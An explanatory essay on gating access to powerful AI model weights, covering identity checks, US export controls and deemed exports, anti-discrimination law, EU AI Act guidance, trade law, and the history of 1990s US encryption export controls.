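# Gated access to powerful AI model weights: identity checks, nondiscrimination and export controls

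## What is being restricted, and how an identity check works

Gated access means giving an AI model only to people or organisations that pass a check on who they are, where they come from or what they want the model for. Developers use it when a model seems too dangerous to release to everyone but too useful to keep in-house. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments have also intervened. In June 2026, the United States issued an order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Much of the vocabulary comes from older systems, mainly banks' customer checks and government export licences.

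### Weights and copies

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a developer runs a very large number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs come out as intended. Llama 3.1 405B, from the US company Meta, has 405 billion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to load it at 405 gigabytes if each weight takes one byte, and at least 810 if each takes two. A laptop has far too little memory to run the model, but the file fits on a portable drive.

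Someone who has the file may therefore still be unable to run the model. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues give, the processors for Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, or $300,000 at the higher precision. But a user can rent processors, and even buying them costs far less than training a leading model from scratch, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller models need far less hardware, and some versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer. Their developers made them by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

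NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, lists three things that change once weights are public. Other people can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), which can also remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model. And users can run it on their own machines without sending data back to the developer, a kind of privacy that appeals to hospitals with patient records and also to people planning crimes.

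No one can recall released weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but it does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central party that could withdraw it. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

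With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers. The user sends requests and receives answers through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs call the model). The provider can log requests, limit their number, fix the model for everyone at once and close accounts. These controls can fail, because users find wordings that get round the safeguards, and API keys, the credentials that programs use to connect, are leaked or stolen. Someone could also steal the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Still, a provider that notices misuse of a hosted model can act on it, whereas a developer will probably never notice misuse of a model running on someone else's computer.

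### From closed to downloadable

A model can be partly accessible, rather than completely secret or fully public. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes seven levels of access.

| Level | What an outsider gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Full control |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Control of the model, but not of the ideas |
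| 2. Query API | Answers from a hosted model | Power to log, filter, limit and cut off use |
| 3. Modular API | Answers, plus a view of some components | The same powers, with more risk of reverse engineering |
| 4. Gated download | A copy, after an application or registration | Some knowledge of who took a copy |
| 5. Non-gated download | A copy, with no questions asked | At most a count of downloads |
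| 6. Fully open | Every component, weights included | Nothing |

With a gated download, the developer learns something about who is taking the file, can make them agree to terms and can withdraw permission later, but withdrawing permission does not delete the file. Brammer judges a gate better than no control at all but its effect "likely limited", largely because a gated model may leak once someone has downloaded it. If each approved recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 recipients and above 99% with 500. One leak puts the model at Level 5 for the whole world. A gate on downloads therefore looks defensible for a small group of recipients, or where a delay of some months is worth having, but much less so for a model that thousands of people will apply for.

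More recent proposals match the strictness of the check to the danger of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would leave deliberately limited models open to anonymous use, require registration for stronger ones, and keep the strongest for vetted organisations and purposes. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds the type of access as a second scale. NTI thinks hosted access with proper oversight can bring a tool to more people. That makes sense because a host can reverse a mistaken decision to admit someone, so it can be less strict about whom it admits.

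### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is self-declaration. The applicant gives a name and a purpose, or ticks a box to accept the licence, and the developer doesn't check the answer against any outside information. This turns away few people with a legitimate use, but it also lets through anyone willing to lie. The developer can only try to enforce the applicant's promise later, and enforcement is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

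Verifying identity means requiring evidence, such as a passport, a payment card or an email address at a known university, instead of taking the applicant's word. The checker then has to confirm that the evidence is genuine and that it belongs to the person at the keyboard. People can get around these checks with forged documents or borrowed accounts. A check at sign-up also doesn't show who is using the account six months later. Even a confirmed identity is poor evidence of intent, because a person with a real passport and no record will pass whatever they are planning. The check also shuts out people who lack the accepted documents, along with some who have them but don't want to send them to an AI company.

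Vetting an organisation and its purpose takes much more work. The reviewer has to check that the organisation exists, that the applicant works there and that the project makes sense. Judging the project requires someone who knows the field, which makes vetting slow and expensive. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for AI tools in biology, would shift part of the work to research institutions, which would vouch for their own people and be accountable for them. Vetting fails when an approved employee misuses the model, or when a project changes after approval into something the developer would have refused. It also favours well-connected applicants, because an independent security researcher may have as good a use for the model as a large firm but nobody to vouch for it. NTI makes the balance between security and equitable access one of its two central principles.

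The remaining kind of check excludes people by category. The developer or the government refuses everyone of a certain nationality, everyone in a certain country, or every company with owners there. Checking nationality requires a citizenship record. Checking location requires a reliable way to tell where a connection comes from, which users can disguise. Checking ownership may require tracing shareholders through several layers of companies and then deciding how large a stake counts. All three are proxies for danger, so the rule doesn't stop misusers outside the category, and it denies access to legitimate users inside it. A better-informed checker could avoid such wrongful exclusions under the other checks, but here they follow from the rule itself, so its defenders have to show that its benefits justify them.

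Developers can combine these checks. A vetted-access programme, which offers approved applicants a more capable or less restricted model, might verify a person's identity, vet their employer and still exclude certain countries.

### Export control, step by step

Legal rules for excluding people by nationality and destination long predate powerful AI models. In the United States, these rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

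Export controls apply to items. BIS defines an item as a commodity, software or "technology", and technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS keeps a list of the items it controls, each with a classification number. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad has to find out whether it needs a licence, which is BIS's permission to export, for that destination and recipient. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence, subject to conditions.

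Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, so a file transfer counts as well as a physical shipment. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. The law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs if the foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or hears about it in conversation, even if no file is transferred. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, explain that there is no more effective way to pass on sensitive know-how than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

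A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (a green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee or asylee. Foreign governments count as foreign persons, and so do companies neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. Ownership is not part of the definition, so restricting companies because they are foreign-owned requires a separate provision. A release to a foreign individual counts as a release to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian national who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom: a release to that person counts as a release to the United Kingdom, even during a visit to the United States. The release needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would need one.

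These rules are hard to apply to model weights. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. Weights are a file of learned numbers, which is not obviously any of the three. Whether showing them to a foreign colleague in California counts as an export therefore depends on how a regulator classifies them. The rules are even harder to apply to hosted access, because the user receives answers while the weights stay where they are.

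According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, unclassified technology or software counts as published, and so falls outside the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The rule makes exceptions for some encryption software and for certain files that machine tools can use to produce firearms, but none for AI models. Read literally, it leaves the less cautious developer with fewer controls. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download are outside the EAR. If the developer instead gives them to fifty vetted laboratories on condition that they pass them to nobody, the weights are unpublished, and every transfer to a foreign laboratory remains subject to the EAR.

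### What banks add

Know your customer, or KYC, is a duty that comes from finance. A bank must identify the customer, find out which people own or control the customer if it is a company, and then monitor the account for activity that does not match what the bank knows about the customer.

KYC combines an identity check with ongoing monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* applies it to biological AI by combining verified identity at entry with automatic screening of the model's outputs and longer-term monitoring for use that does not fit the declared research. It argues that identity checks and monitoring are both needed, because a user who passes the check may gradually slide into misuse, and monitoring without identity can reveal the misuse but not who is behind it. If that is right, it is a strong argument against gated downloads. A developer can identify an applicant and trace a company's owners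 before handing over the weights but cannot monitor use after the download, so full KYC is possible only with hosted access.

### Three things to measure

Whether any of these checks is worthwhile depends on how many would-be misusers it stops, how many of those people then find a substitute (another model or tool that serves the same purpose), and how many legitimate users it refuses. The first two numbers together determine how much misuse a check can prevent, and refusing legitimate users is a large part of the harm it does.

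None of them is easy to observe. A provider can count the accounts it closes, but not the misusers who pass unnoticed or those who saw the form and never applied. It therefore cannot tell from a long list of blocked accounts whether its check stops most misusers or very few.

Substitutes are part of a longer argument about marginal risk, which NTIA defines as the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technologies already pose. NTIA says policymakers should also consider what a future release would add to the open models already in circulation. By the same test, refusing an applicant achieves little if they can download something nearly as good. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, which suggests that restricting a closed model often delays access to similar capabilities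 by months. That delay can matter, for example if defenders use it to repair software. The same report also objects to judging releases by marginal risk, because each may add only a little risk compared with the last while a series of them can add a great deal.

The provider has a record of every refusal, but that isn't enough to count wrongful exclusions. Someone has to review the refusals to find out which were mistakes, and the record leaves out applicants who were put off by a request for a passport.

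## Nationality checks and the rules against discrimination

Export controls sometimes require an American company to keep foreigners away from its technology, while civil rights law often forbids it to treat people differently because they are foreign. A company can usually obey both, because the main hiring statute allows discrimination that another law requires. It risks violating civil rights law when it excludes more people than export controls require, whether from caution or a misreading of the rules.

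### Hiring, and the General Motors settlement

The hiring statute, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (8 U.S.C. 1324b), applies to employers with more than three employees and covers hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee. Together with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it forbids them to reject people because of their national origin if those people may legally work. Protection against discrimination over citizenship status is narrower and covers only "protected individuals", meaning US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It does not cover people on work visas. The exception for legal requirements applies only to citizenship status, and it includes requirements set by regulations, executive orders and government contracts.

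Some employers have taken export controls to restrict whom they can hire. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet first issued in 2023, explains why this is wrong. The export rules contain no hiring requirements, and they let every "US person" at a US company, a category that includes some noncitizens, work with controlled items without a licence. An employer may check whether someone is a US person, but should do so only if the job involves controlled items. It should also keep that check separate from Form I-9, which every new employee completes to prove permission to work, because the law lets employees choose which of the accepted documents to show for that form.

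According to the Justice Department, General Motors required permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment until at least September 2021. The passport was irrelevant, since permanent residents need no export licence whatever their nationality. The department also said that from at least July 2019 until May 2021, the company combined its export check with its check on permission to work, and so made newly hired non-citizens provide specific documents that were not legally required. In April 2023, General Motors settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023, *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias*).

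That is a small sum for a carmaker, whereas releasing controlled technology without a licence can lead to criminal charges. A compliance officer comparing the two risks has good reason to ask for too many documents. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the department's expectations might make it harder for companies to comply with export controls. This seems a fair complaint about paperwork, because the employer has to run two checks on the same person and file the results separately. It does not justify excluding people whom the export rules allow to have access.

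### Four members of staff

Suppose a laboratory holds the weights of a model that the US government has classified as controlled technology, and needs a licence to give foreign persons access to them. Its staff include a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee and an engineer on a work visa.

| Employee | Licence needed for access? | Does section 1324b protect them from a "citizens only" hiring rule? |
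|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | No | Not affected by the rule |
| Permanent resident | No | Usually |
| Refugee | No | Yes |
| Engineer on a work visa | Depends on the technology and the person's country | No, though discrimination over national origin is still unlawful |

The first three can open the file immediately. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* places almost everyone else in the country under the deemed-export rule, including students, airline crews and diplomats. If the engineer needs a licence, the laboratory can apply for one and keep the engineer away from the weights in the meantime.

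A "citizens only" rule is too broad because it excludes permanent residents and refugees, whom export controls treat the same as citizens. Using the rule in hiring is also unlawful, because no law requires the laboratory to exclude them. A direct government order could change that, as the June 2026 order covering Anthropic's foreign staff may have done. Without such an order, the statute at most allows the laboratory to prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

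The table includes the word "usually" because a permanent resident who does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible leaves the protected group but stays exempt from the deemed-export rule. An engineer who has held a green card for fifteen years and never applied for citizenship may therefore see the controlled weights without a licence, but cannot use section 1324b to challenge an employer who hires only citizens.

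### The security case

Nationality is a crude measure of risk, but there are serious reasons to use it. Export controls mainly aim to limit what foreign governments obtain, and a government can pressure its citizens through its laws or their relatives at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for instance, obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Employers can rarely detect such pressure, but they can check nationality. Because nobody can recall leaked weights, a nationality rule may be worth having even if nearly everyone it excludes is harmless.

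Suppose a laboratory employs 900 US persons and 100 people on visas. If a visa holder were ten times as likely as a US person to pass the weights to a foreign state, excluding the visa holders would prevent about 53% of the expected leaks. If the two groups were equally likely to leak, it would prevent only 10%. In both cases the laboratory would lose the work of 100 people, almost all of whom would have leaked nothing and some of whom might have helped protect the weights.

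The EAR's test doesn't fit this argument very well. The deemed-export rule exempts naturalised citizens and green card holders, who may have just as many relatives abroad as visa holders. For everyone else, the test depends only on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The separate US rules on arms exports (ITAR) are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. This probably catches more people who are open to pressure, but it certainly also restricts more people who aren't.

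Looking closely at the individual would be better than either. BIS's *Deemed exports* says that where someone's status is uncertain, the bureau will consider their family, professional, financial and employment ties. Those ties are much closer to what a security officer wants to know, but investigating them takes time, which is presumably why the bureau does it only in doubtful cases. A licensing system at least lets officials approve a particular engineer, so it is easier to defend than a flat ban.

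### Refusing a customer

Section 1324b does not help someone who has been refused an account or a download, but a much older law, 42 U.S.C. 1981, might. It gives all persons within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts as "white citizens". Congress took the wording partly from an 1866 act that protected freed slaves and partly from a section of an 1870 act. That section responded to California's mistreatment of Chinese immigrants, and it protected "all persons" rather than "citizens".

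Courts long disagreed about whether the statute stops private companies from refusing people because they are not citizens, which lawyers call alienage discrimination. Two of the main cases involved customers. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a bank had refused Jeetendra Bhandari a credit card partly because he was not a citizen. The full Fifth Circuit decided by seven votes to six that the statute's ban on alienage discrimination applied only to governments. In *Duane v. Geico* (1994), an insurer had refused to cover a man's home because he was not a citizen. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided that he could sue.

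By then Congress had amended the statute, in 1991, to cover discrimination by private parties explicitly. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), a carpenters' union had removed a Jamaican citizen from an elected post. The Second Circuit held that the amendment applied to alienage as well as race and had superseded the reasoning in Bhandari's case. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, matters most for AI companies. In its *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalised American, alleged that Meta had passed him over for visa holders whom it could pay less. Meta did not dispute that section 1981 protects non-citizens, and a majority held that it also protects citizens. The court also noted that the statute protects people who are prevented from making a contract, as well as those who already have one. A judge let the case go ahead in February 2025, according to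 Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025).

A Californian provider that refused paid accounts to every non-citizen in the United States, without a government instruction to do so, would be taking a serious legal risk. It might also face a claim if it gave non-citizen staff worse access than citizen staff, since section 1981 covers the terms and conditions of an existing contract. Even a laboratory employee on a visa, whom section 1324b does not protect from citizenship discrimination, might have a claim if the employer refused access when no export licence was required.

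Section 1981 protects people within the jurisdiction of the United States, so it is unlikely to apply when a provider refuses customers in other countries. It covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not on national origin alone. A ban on only Chinese citizens is hard to classify, because the provider would probably call it a distinction of national origin, while an applicant would call it one of alienage or ancestry. It is also unclear whether a free download under a licence counts as a contract under the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981’s Contract Clause* notes that courts' analysis can vary with the kind of contractual relationship.

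Export control gives the provider a further defence. The Second Circuit reasoned that an employer who rejects someone for being in the country illegally is discriminating on the basis of non-compliance with federal law, not alienage. A provider that withholds a model because it lacks the required export licence could argue similarly, but it would have to show that a licence was required. Congress itself may distinguish between citizens and foreigners, the Ninth Circuit noted, if the distinction is rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A nationality rule that would be unlawful as a company's own policy may therefore be lawful when the federal government imposes it.

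In 2012, a clerk at an Apple shop near Atlanta heard 19-year-old Sahar Sabet speaking Farsi with her uncle, asked where they were from and refused to sell her an iPad, citing Apple's export policy (WGBH, *No iPads or iPhones for You, Apple Store Clerk Tells Iranians*, 2012). Sabet was a US citizen. The digital rights group EFF said the clerk was wrong, but added that a refusal could have been right in slightly different circumstances, because US sanctions forbid exporting goods if the seller knows or has reason to know that they are meant for Iran. The rule depended on where the iPad was going, but the clerk relied on Sabet's language and family background. An AI provider that guesses nationality from a name or a language setting could make the same mistake with thousands of applicants.

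### Europe's condition for open models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most specific official statement on identity checks for model weights. The statement sets a condition for an exemption under the EU's AI Act, so it applies only to providers that want the exemption. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A provider is exempt from these three duties if it publishes the model, including the weights, under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

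To qualify for the exemption, the provider must let anyone interested obtain the model freely. The European Commission nonetheless accepts "reasonable safety and security measures, such as user verification processes", as long as they do not "unfairly discriminate" against anyone, for instance by country of origin. A provider may therefore ask for a passport, but it will probably lose the exemption if it refuses people because of their nationality. It can still release the model if it completes the paperwork that the exemption would have spared it. The word "unfairly" leaves some doubt about whether a provider would also lose the exemption for refusals that export law requires.

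A provider that asks for a passport would lose the exemption unless it uses the data strictly for the security of the model and gains nothing commercially. The Commission otherwise treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as a form of payment. Ordinary data protection law also applies.

The verification the Commission permits would achieve little, because the licence must also let every recipient pass the model on. Anyone the provider refuses can get a copy from someone it accepted. A provider that forbids redistribution to prevent this loses the exemption, as does one that allows only research use. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, a class the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission's nondiscrimination condition therefore mostly does not apply to the most capable models, which a developer has most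 reason to gate.

The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 binds private companies. It forbids traders that sell in the EU from refusing customers there, or giving them worse terms, because of nationality, place of residence or place of establishment. It protects EU citizens, people who live in an EU country, and businesses established there that buy for their own use. It would therefore seem to protect a Chinese citizen living in Berlin, at least when buying across a border, but not one living in Shanghai. Hosted access to a model looks like an electronically supplied service, which the Regulation covers. Its coverage of downloads is less certain,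 because it treats copyright-protected content differently and it is not settled whether copyright protects weights.

The Regulation allows a provider to refuse a sale that EU law, or a national law compatible with it, forbids. It has no equivalent exception for US orders. An American provider that obeyed a US order to refuse the customer in Berlin could in principle break EU law, and this is one of the few cases where export control and nondiscrimination might conflict directly.

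### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules bind governments, so a person who is refused a model cannot use them to sue the provider. Only another member government can bring a complaint. The most-favoured-nation rule requires a member to give every other member treatment as good as it gives any country. In the agreement on goods, the rule covers exports as well as imports, so requiring a licence for only some destinations conflicts with it on its face. In the agreement on services, the rule protects foreign services and their suppliers. A foreign customer refused access to an American model is neither, so it is doubtful that the rule covers hosted access. It is unsettled whether downloadable weights are a good or a service.

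Even where the rule applies, both agreements have a security exception. A government may take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, decided that it could review whether the circumstances existed. But the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December of that year, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade law is therefore unlikely to prevent a determined government from restricting a model by country.

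### Open source and open research

Some objections to nationality checks rest on norms rather than law. The best known of these norms is the Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. Clause 5 bars a licence from discriminating against any person or group, and clause 6 bars it from ruling out a field of use, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative's commentary allows a licence to include a reminder about export law, but not to make the restrictions part of its own terms. A developer who breaks these clauses commits no offence, but its model isn't open source by the Initiative's definition, and programmers who care about the definition may refuse to build on it.

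The Commission permits more restrictions on use than the Initiative does. It allows an open-source licence to restrict applications that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and rests on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Initiative's Clause 6 does not allow this. The two largely agree on restrictions by origin.

Universities also have a norm of open research, which has legal consequences in the United States. BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes from the EAR technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. This fundamental research exclusion allows a professor to discuss unpublished results with a foreign doctoral student without a licence. Research counts as fundamental only if its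 results are ordinarily published and shared widely and the researchers have accepted no restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons.

A project can therefore lose the exclusion if its sponsor insists that no foreigners take part. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* says the exclusion does not apply if the university accepts a contract clause forbidding the participation of foreign persons. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* takes a similar position on federally funded work with controls on access and dissemination. The regulation is a little less strict. If the US government funds the research and limits the participation of non-citizens, the results can still qualify once the researchers have met all the conditions and are free to publish. The universities' stricter rule is easier to administer and protects their practice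 of admitting students of any nationality, but signing such a clause does not in itself break export law.

The exclusion also does not cover material the researchers were given to work with. If a company lends a university the weights of a controlled model, the weights stay controlled, and a student on a visa may need a licence to work with them even if the team will publish everything it finds. If the company also insists on a team without foreign members and the project loses the exclusion, the team's unpublished results may become subject to the EAR as well. The university might then need a licence to discuss them with foreign students elsewhere in the department.

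## US export controls on cryptography, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software within North America while letting people there download it freely. Universities and software companies screened downloaders with declarations, address forms and location checks, either because the government demanded it or to avoid legal trouble. Anyone who received the software could easily copy it and pass it on, so their checks were an early test of identity checks on files that are easy to share.

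### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Armies and diplomats depend on it, and intelligence agencies want to read other countries' messages, so the United States controlled it under its arms export rules. FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet* explains that encryption software counted as a "defense article" or "munition", so sending it to any country except Canada required a State Department licence.

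On 30 December 1996 the State Department removed all cryptography from its munitions list except items designed specifically for military use (Federal Register, *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations*, 1996). The Commerce Department took over control of the removed items and kept most of the restrictions. In its own rule, Commerce said that people abroad could use encryption software to harm national security, foreign policy and law enforcement (Federal Register, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, 1996). It also said that it controlled the software because of what it could do on a computer, not because of any information it might convey. Programmers who considered their code a form of speech were already challenging that distinction in court.

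Commerce also removed two of the usual grounds for avoiding export controls on encryption. Encryption software, unlike almost all other software, stayed under the EAR even after publication. Exporters could also no longer argue that a control was pointless because foreign companies sold comparable products. President Clinton had determined that exports might do harm even where foreign equivalents existed, and that disclosing the facts about those equivalents in court would expose classified information.

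### Forty bits for foreigners

A company could export encryption if it was weak enough. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. An attacker who knows the encryption method can try every possible key, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the 40-bit version. He used 120 workstations and two parallel supercomputers for eight days, according to Netscape's statement to the press in Shank (1995), *Netscape security*. If a complete search took eight days, the same machines would have needed the following times for longer keys.

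| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,400 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 7 × 10²⁴ years |

Faster computers shorten these times. A copy of Netscape's statement posted under the title *key challenge* puts the work at 64 MIPS-years, or 64 years on a machine that carries out a million instructions a second. A processor that carries out 100 billion a second would finish in under six hours. DES, then the US government's standard cipher, used 56-bit keys. In July 1996 the programmer Peter Trei (1996) estimated that volunteers pooling their machines might just manage to find one, and in June 1997 volunteers did. This kind of search still cannot find the 128-bit keys.

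The export limit also affected Americans. Some companies had evidently preferred to sell one weak version to everybody so that they didn't have to run a check. Trei wrote that the 1995 break let engineers argue successfully that a company could no longer release only an export-strength product. Trei knew of at least one other company that began producing two versions as a direct result.

The export status of weak ciphers sometimes depended on keeping their designs secret. Peter Gutmann (1996), a cryptographer in New Zealand, quotes a 1992 document in which RSA, the company that owned the ciphers RC2 and RC4, said their details had not been published "in order to maintain their special export status". Web shopping came to depend on RC4, the cipher in Netscape's browser, but outside experts could not openly examine it until an anonymous poster leaked it in 1994.

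### From a label to a form

The first attempt to keep a strong encryption program in the country was a label reading "US only". Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files, and on 5 June 1991 gave it to friends to put online. One of them posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups that computers around the world copied from one another. According to *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001), Zimmermann had asked for the label, believing that it controlled where Usenet sent the message, but it only advised readers. US Customs took an interest after the second version came out in September 1992, and Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation (*PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann, 2021). Prosecutors dropped it in early 1996 without bringing charges.

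MIT relied on users to declare their own eligibility. Jeffrey Schiller's *MIT has released PGP 2.6* (1994) announced a new version of PGP on 24 May 1994. Anyone could download the manual, but to get the program, users had to read two licences, log in to a server and answer some questions. The server then gave them the name of a hidden directory containing the files, which soon expired so that people could not simply pass it on. By 1996 MIT described its rule as allowing downloads by US citizens in the United States or Canadian citizens in Canada. Its form for a related program, Schiller's *PGPfone Distribution Authorization Form for Canada* (1996), also required that Canadians obtain the software for use in Canada or for return to the United States.

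MIT's wording excluded US permanent residents, which was stricter than other distributors thought necessary. *Encryption Software Access*, a download page for the communications program Kermit, had three yes-or-no questions about the user's location, citizenship and knowledge of the export rules. Green card holders qualified under the citizenship question. MIT's wording would have kept an honest green card holder from getting its copy of PGP, although a user anywhere could have obtained it by lying.

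Netscape did more checking. Tech Monitor reported that Netscape spent months negotiating with the State Department before it could offer the 128-bit browser to US citizens and residents over the internet. Until then, they had to buy it. *Reuters coverage of the Netscape release* (Allen, 1996) reproduces a news report of 17 July 1996 on the clearance. Officials had worried that internet users overseas, possibly including terrorist groups, would download the browser.

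Applicants had to give Netscape their name, address, email address and telephone number. A user of a cryptography mailing list asked why, when MIT only asked people to agree to obey the law. Jeff Weinstein (1996), a Netscape engineer, replied that the State Department had approved MIT's system under an "old policy". He said that under a new policy, which was not yet finished, Netscape had agreed to collect the details and keep them in case investigators needed them. Netscape warned applicants on the form that it logged every submission and that false statements broke the arms rules. Anyone who objected could use the weak version or buy the strong one in an American shop.

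Netscape's server also checked the answers against one another. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, gave a Cleveland address and postcode but typed a New York area code by mistake, and the server rejected his application. He eventually got the browser "with much help" from someone at Netscape, according to a message that Lucky Green (1996) quotes. This is one of the few recorded rejections of a particular person, and Junger was entitled to the software. A consistency check can catch careless liars, but it also catches honest people who make mistakes. It does not verify that the address belongs to the applicant, so someone else's real address would have passed.

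Microsoft (1996) introduced a similar system for its 128-bit browser on 13 August. Users completed an online affidavit, and Microsoft checked that the request came from within the United States. It offered the 40-bit version worldwide on the same day.

### When a posting became an export

The Commerce rule of December 1996 turned these arrangements into law. Its section 734.2(b)(9) defined making encryption software available on an internet site that people abroad could reach as an export, unless the publisher took adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. The publisher had to do three things:

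- check the address of every computer requesting the file and verify that it was in the United States;
- notify the recipient that export controls covered the software;
- have the recipient acknowledge understanding this.

Commerce could also approve other precautions in writing.

The check depended on the downloader's location. The normal definition of an export includes releases to foreigners inside the United States. For encryption software, the rule used a narrower definition that covered sending the software out of the country or giving it to a foreign embassy or affiliate. Read literally, it allowed a French student in Boston to download a browser with strong encryption but prevented an American in Paris from doing so. The check therefore avoided most of the problems with nationality that arise in hiring. It was also inexpensive to automate, unlike a passport check in 1996.

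But there were no precautions after the download. A person in Boston who had lawfully obtained a copy could send it abroad in seconds. This was an offence, but nobody monitored it. A leak was close to inevitable, as it is with any gated download that has thousands of recipients.

The rule also exempted books, so encryption code was controlled on a disk but not on paper. MIT Press sold Zimmermann's 900-page book *PGP: Source Code and Internals* for $60. When PGP 5.0 came out in 1997, its publisher also released the source code in print, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the working program. Commerce had noticed the gap and reserved the right to control scannable print as well.

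### How fast the copies travelled

Dated reports of copies abroad show that none of these checks kept a program inside the United States for long. PGP had volunteer developers around the world soon after its release in June 1991, and version 2.0 came out in about ten foreign languages fifteen months later. MIT released PGP 2.6 on 24 May 1994, and on 8 June Adam Shostack (1994) told the same mailing list that a server at the University of Milan had a copy. Shostack mentioned several variants of the program, so some of the files on that server may not have been MIT's.

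The browser seems to have spread abroad even faster. Replying to Junger in July 1996, Green wrote that the American version was already available from the usual foreign servers. Netscape had opened its download only that month. However, Americans had been able to buy the same strong browser before then, and the foreign copies may have come from a shop purchase. If so, they left by a route that the download form did not cover. All these dates are upper limits, since a copy could have left the country well before anyone mentioned it on a mailing list.

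Other people obtained strong encryption without taking any American code. The Australian programmer Eric Young worked from the published specification to write SSLeay, a free implementation of the protocol Netscape used to secure web connections. Weinstein recalled in a January 1996 message that someone from the State Department had called to ask whether Netscape had helped. Netscape had not, and Young had been able to test his program against others over the internet.

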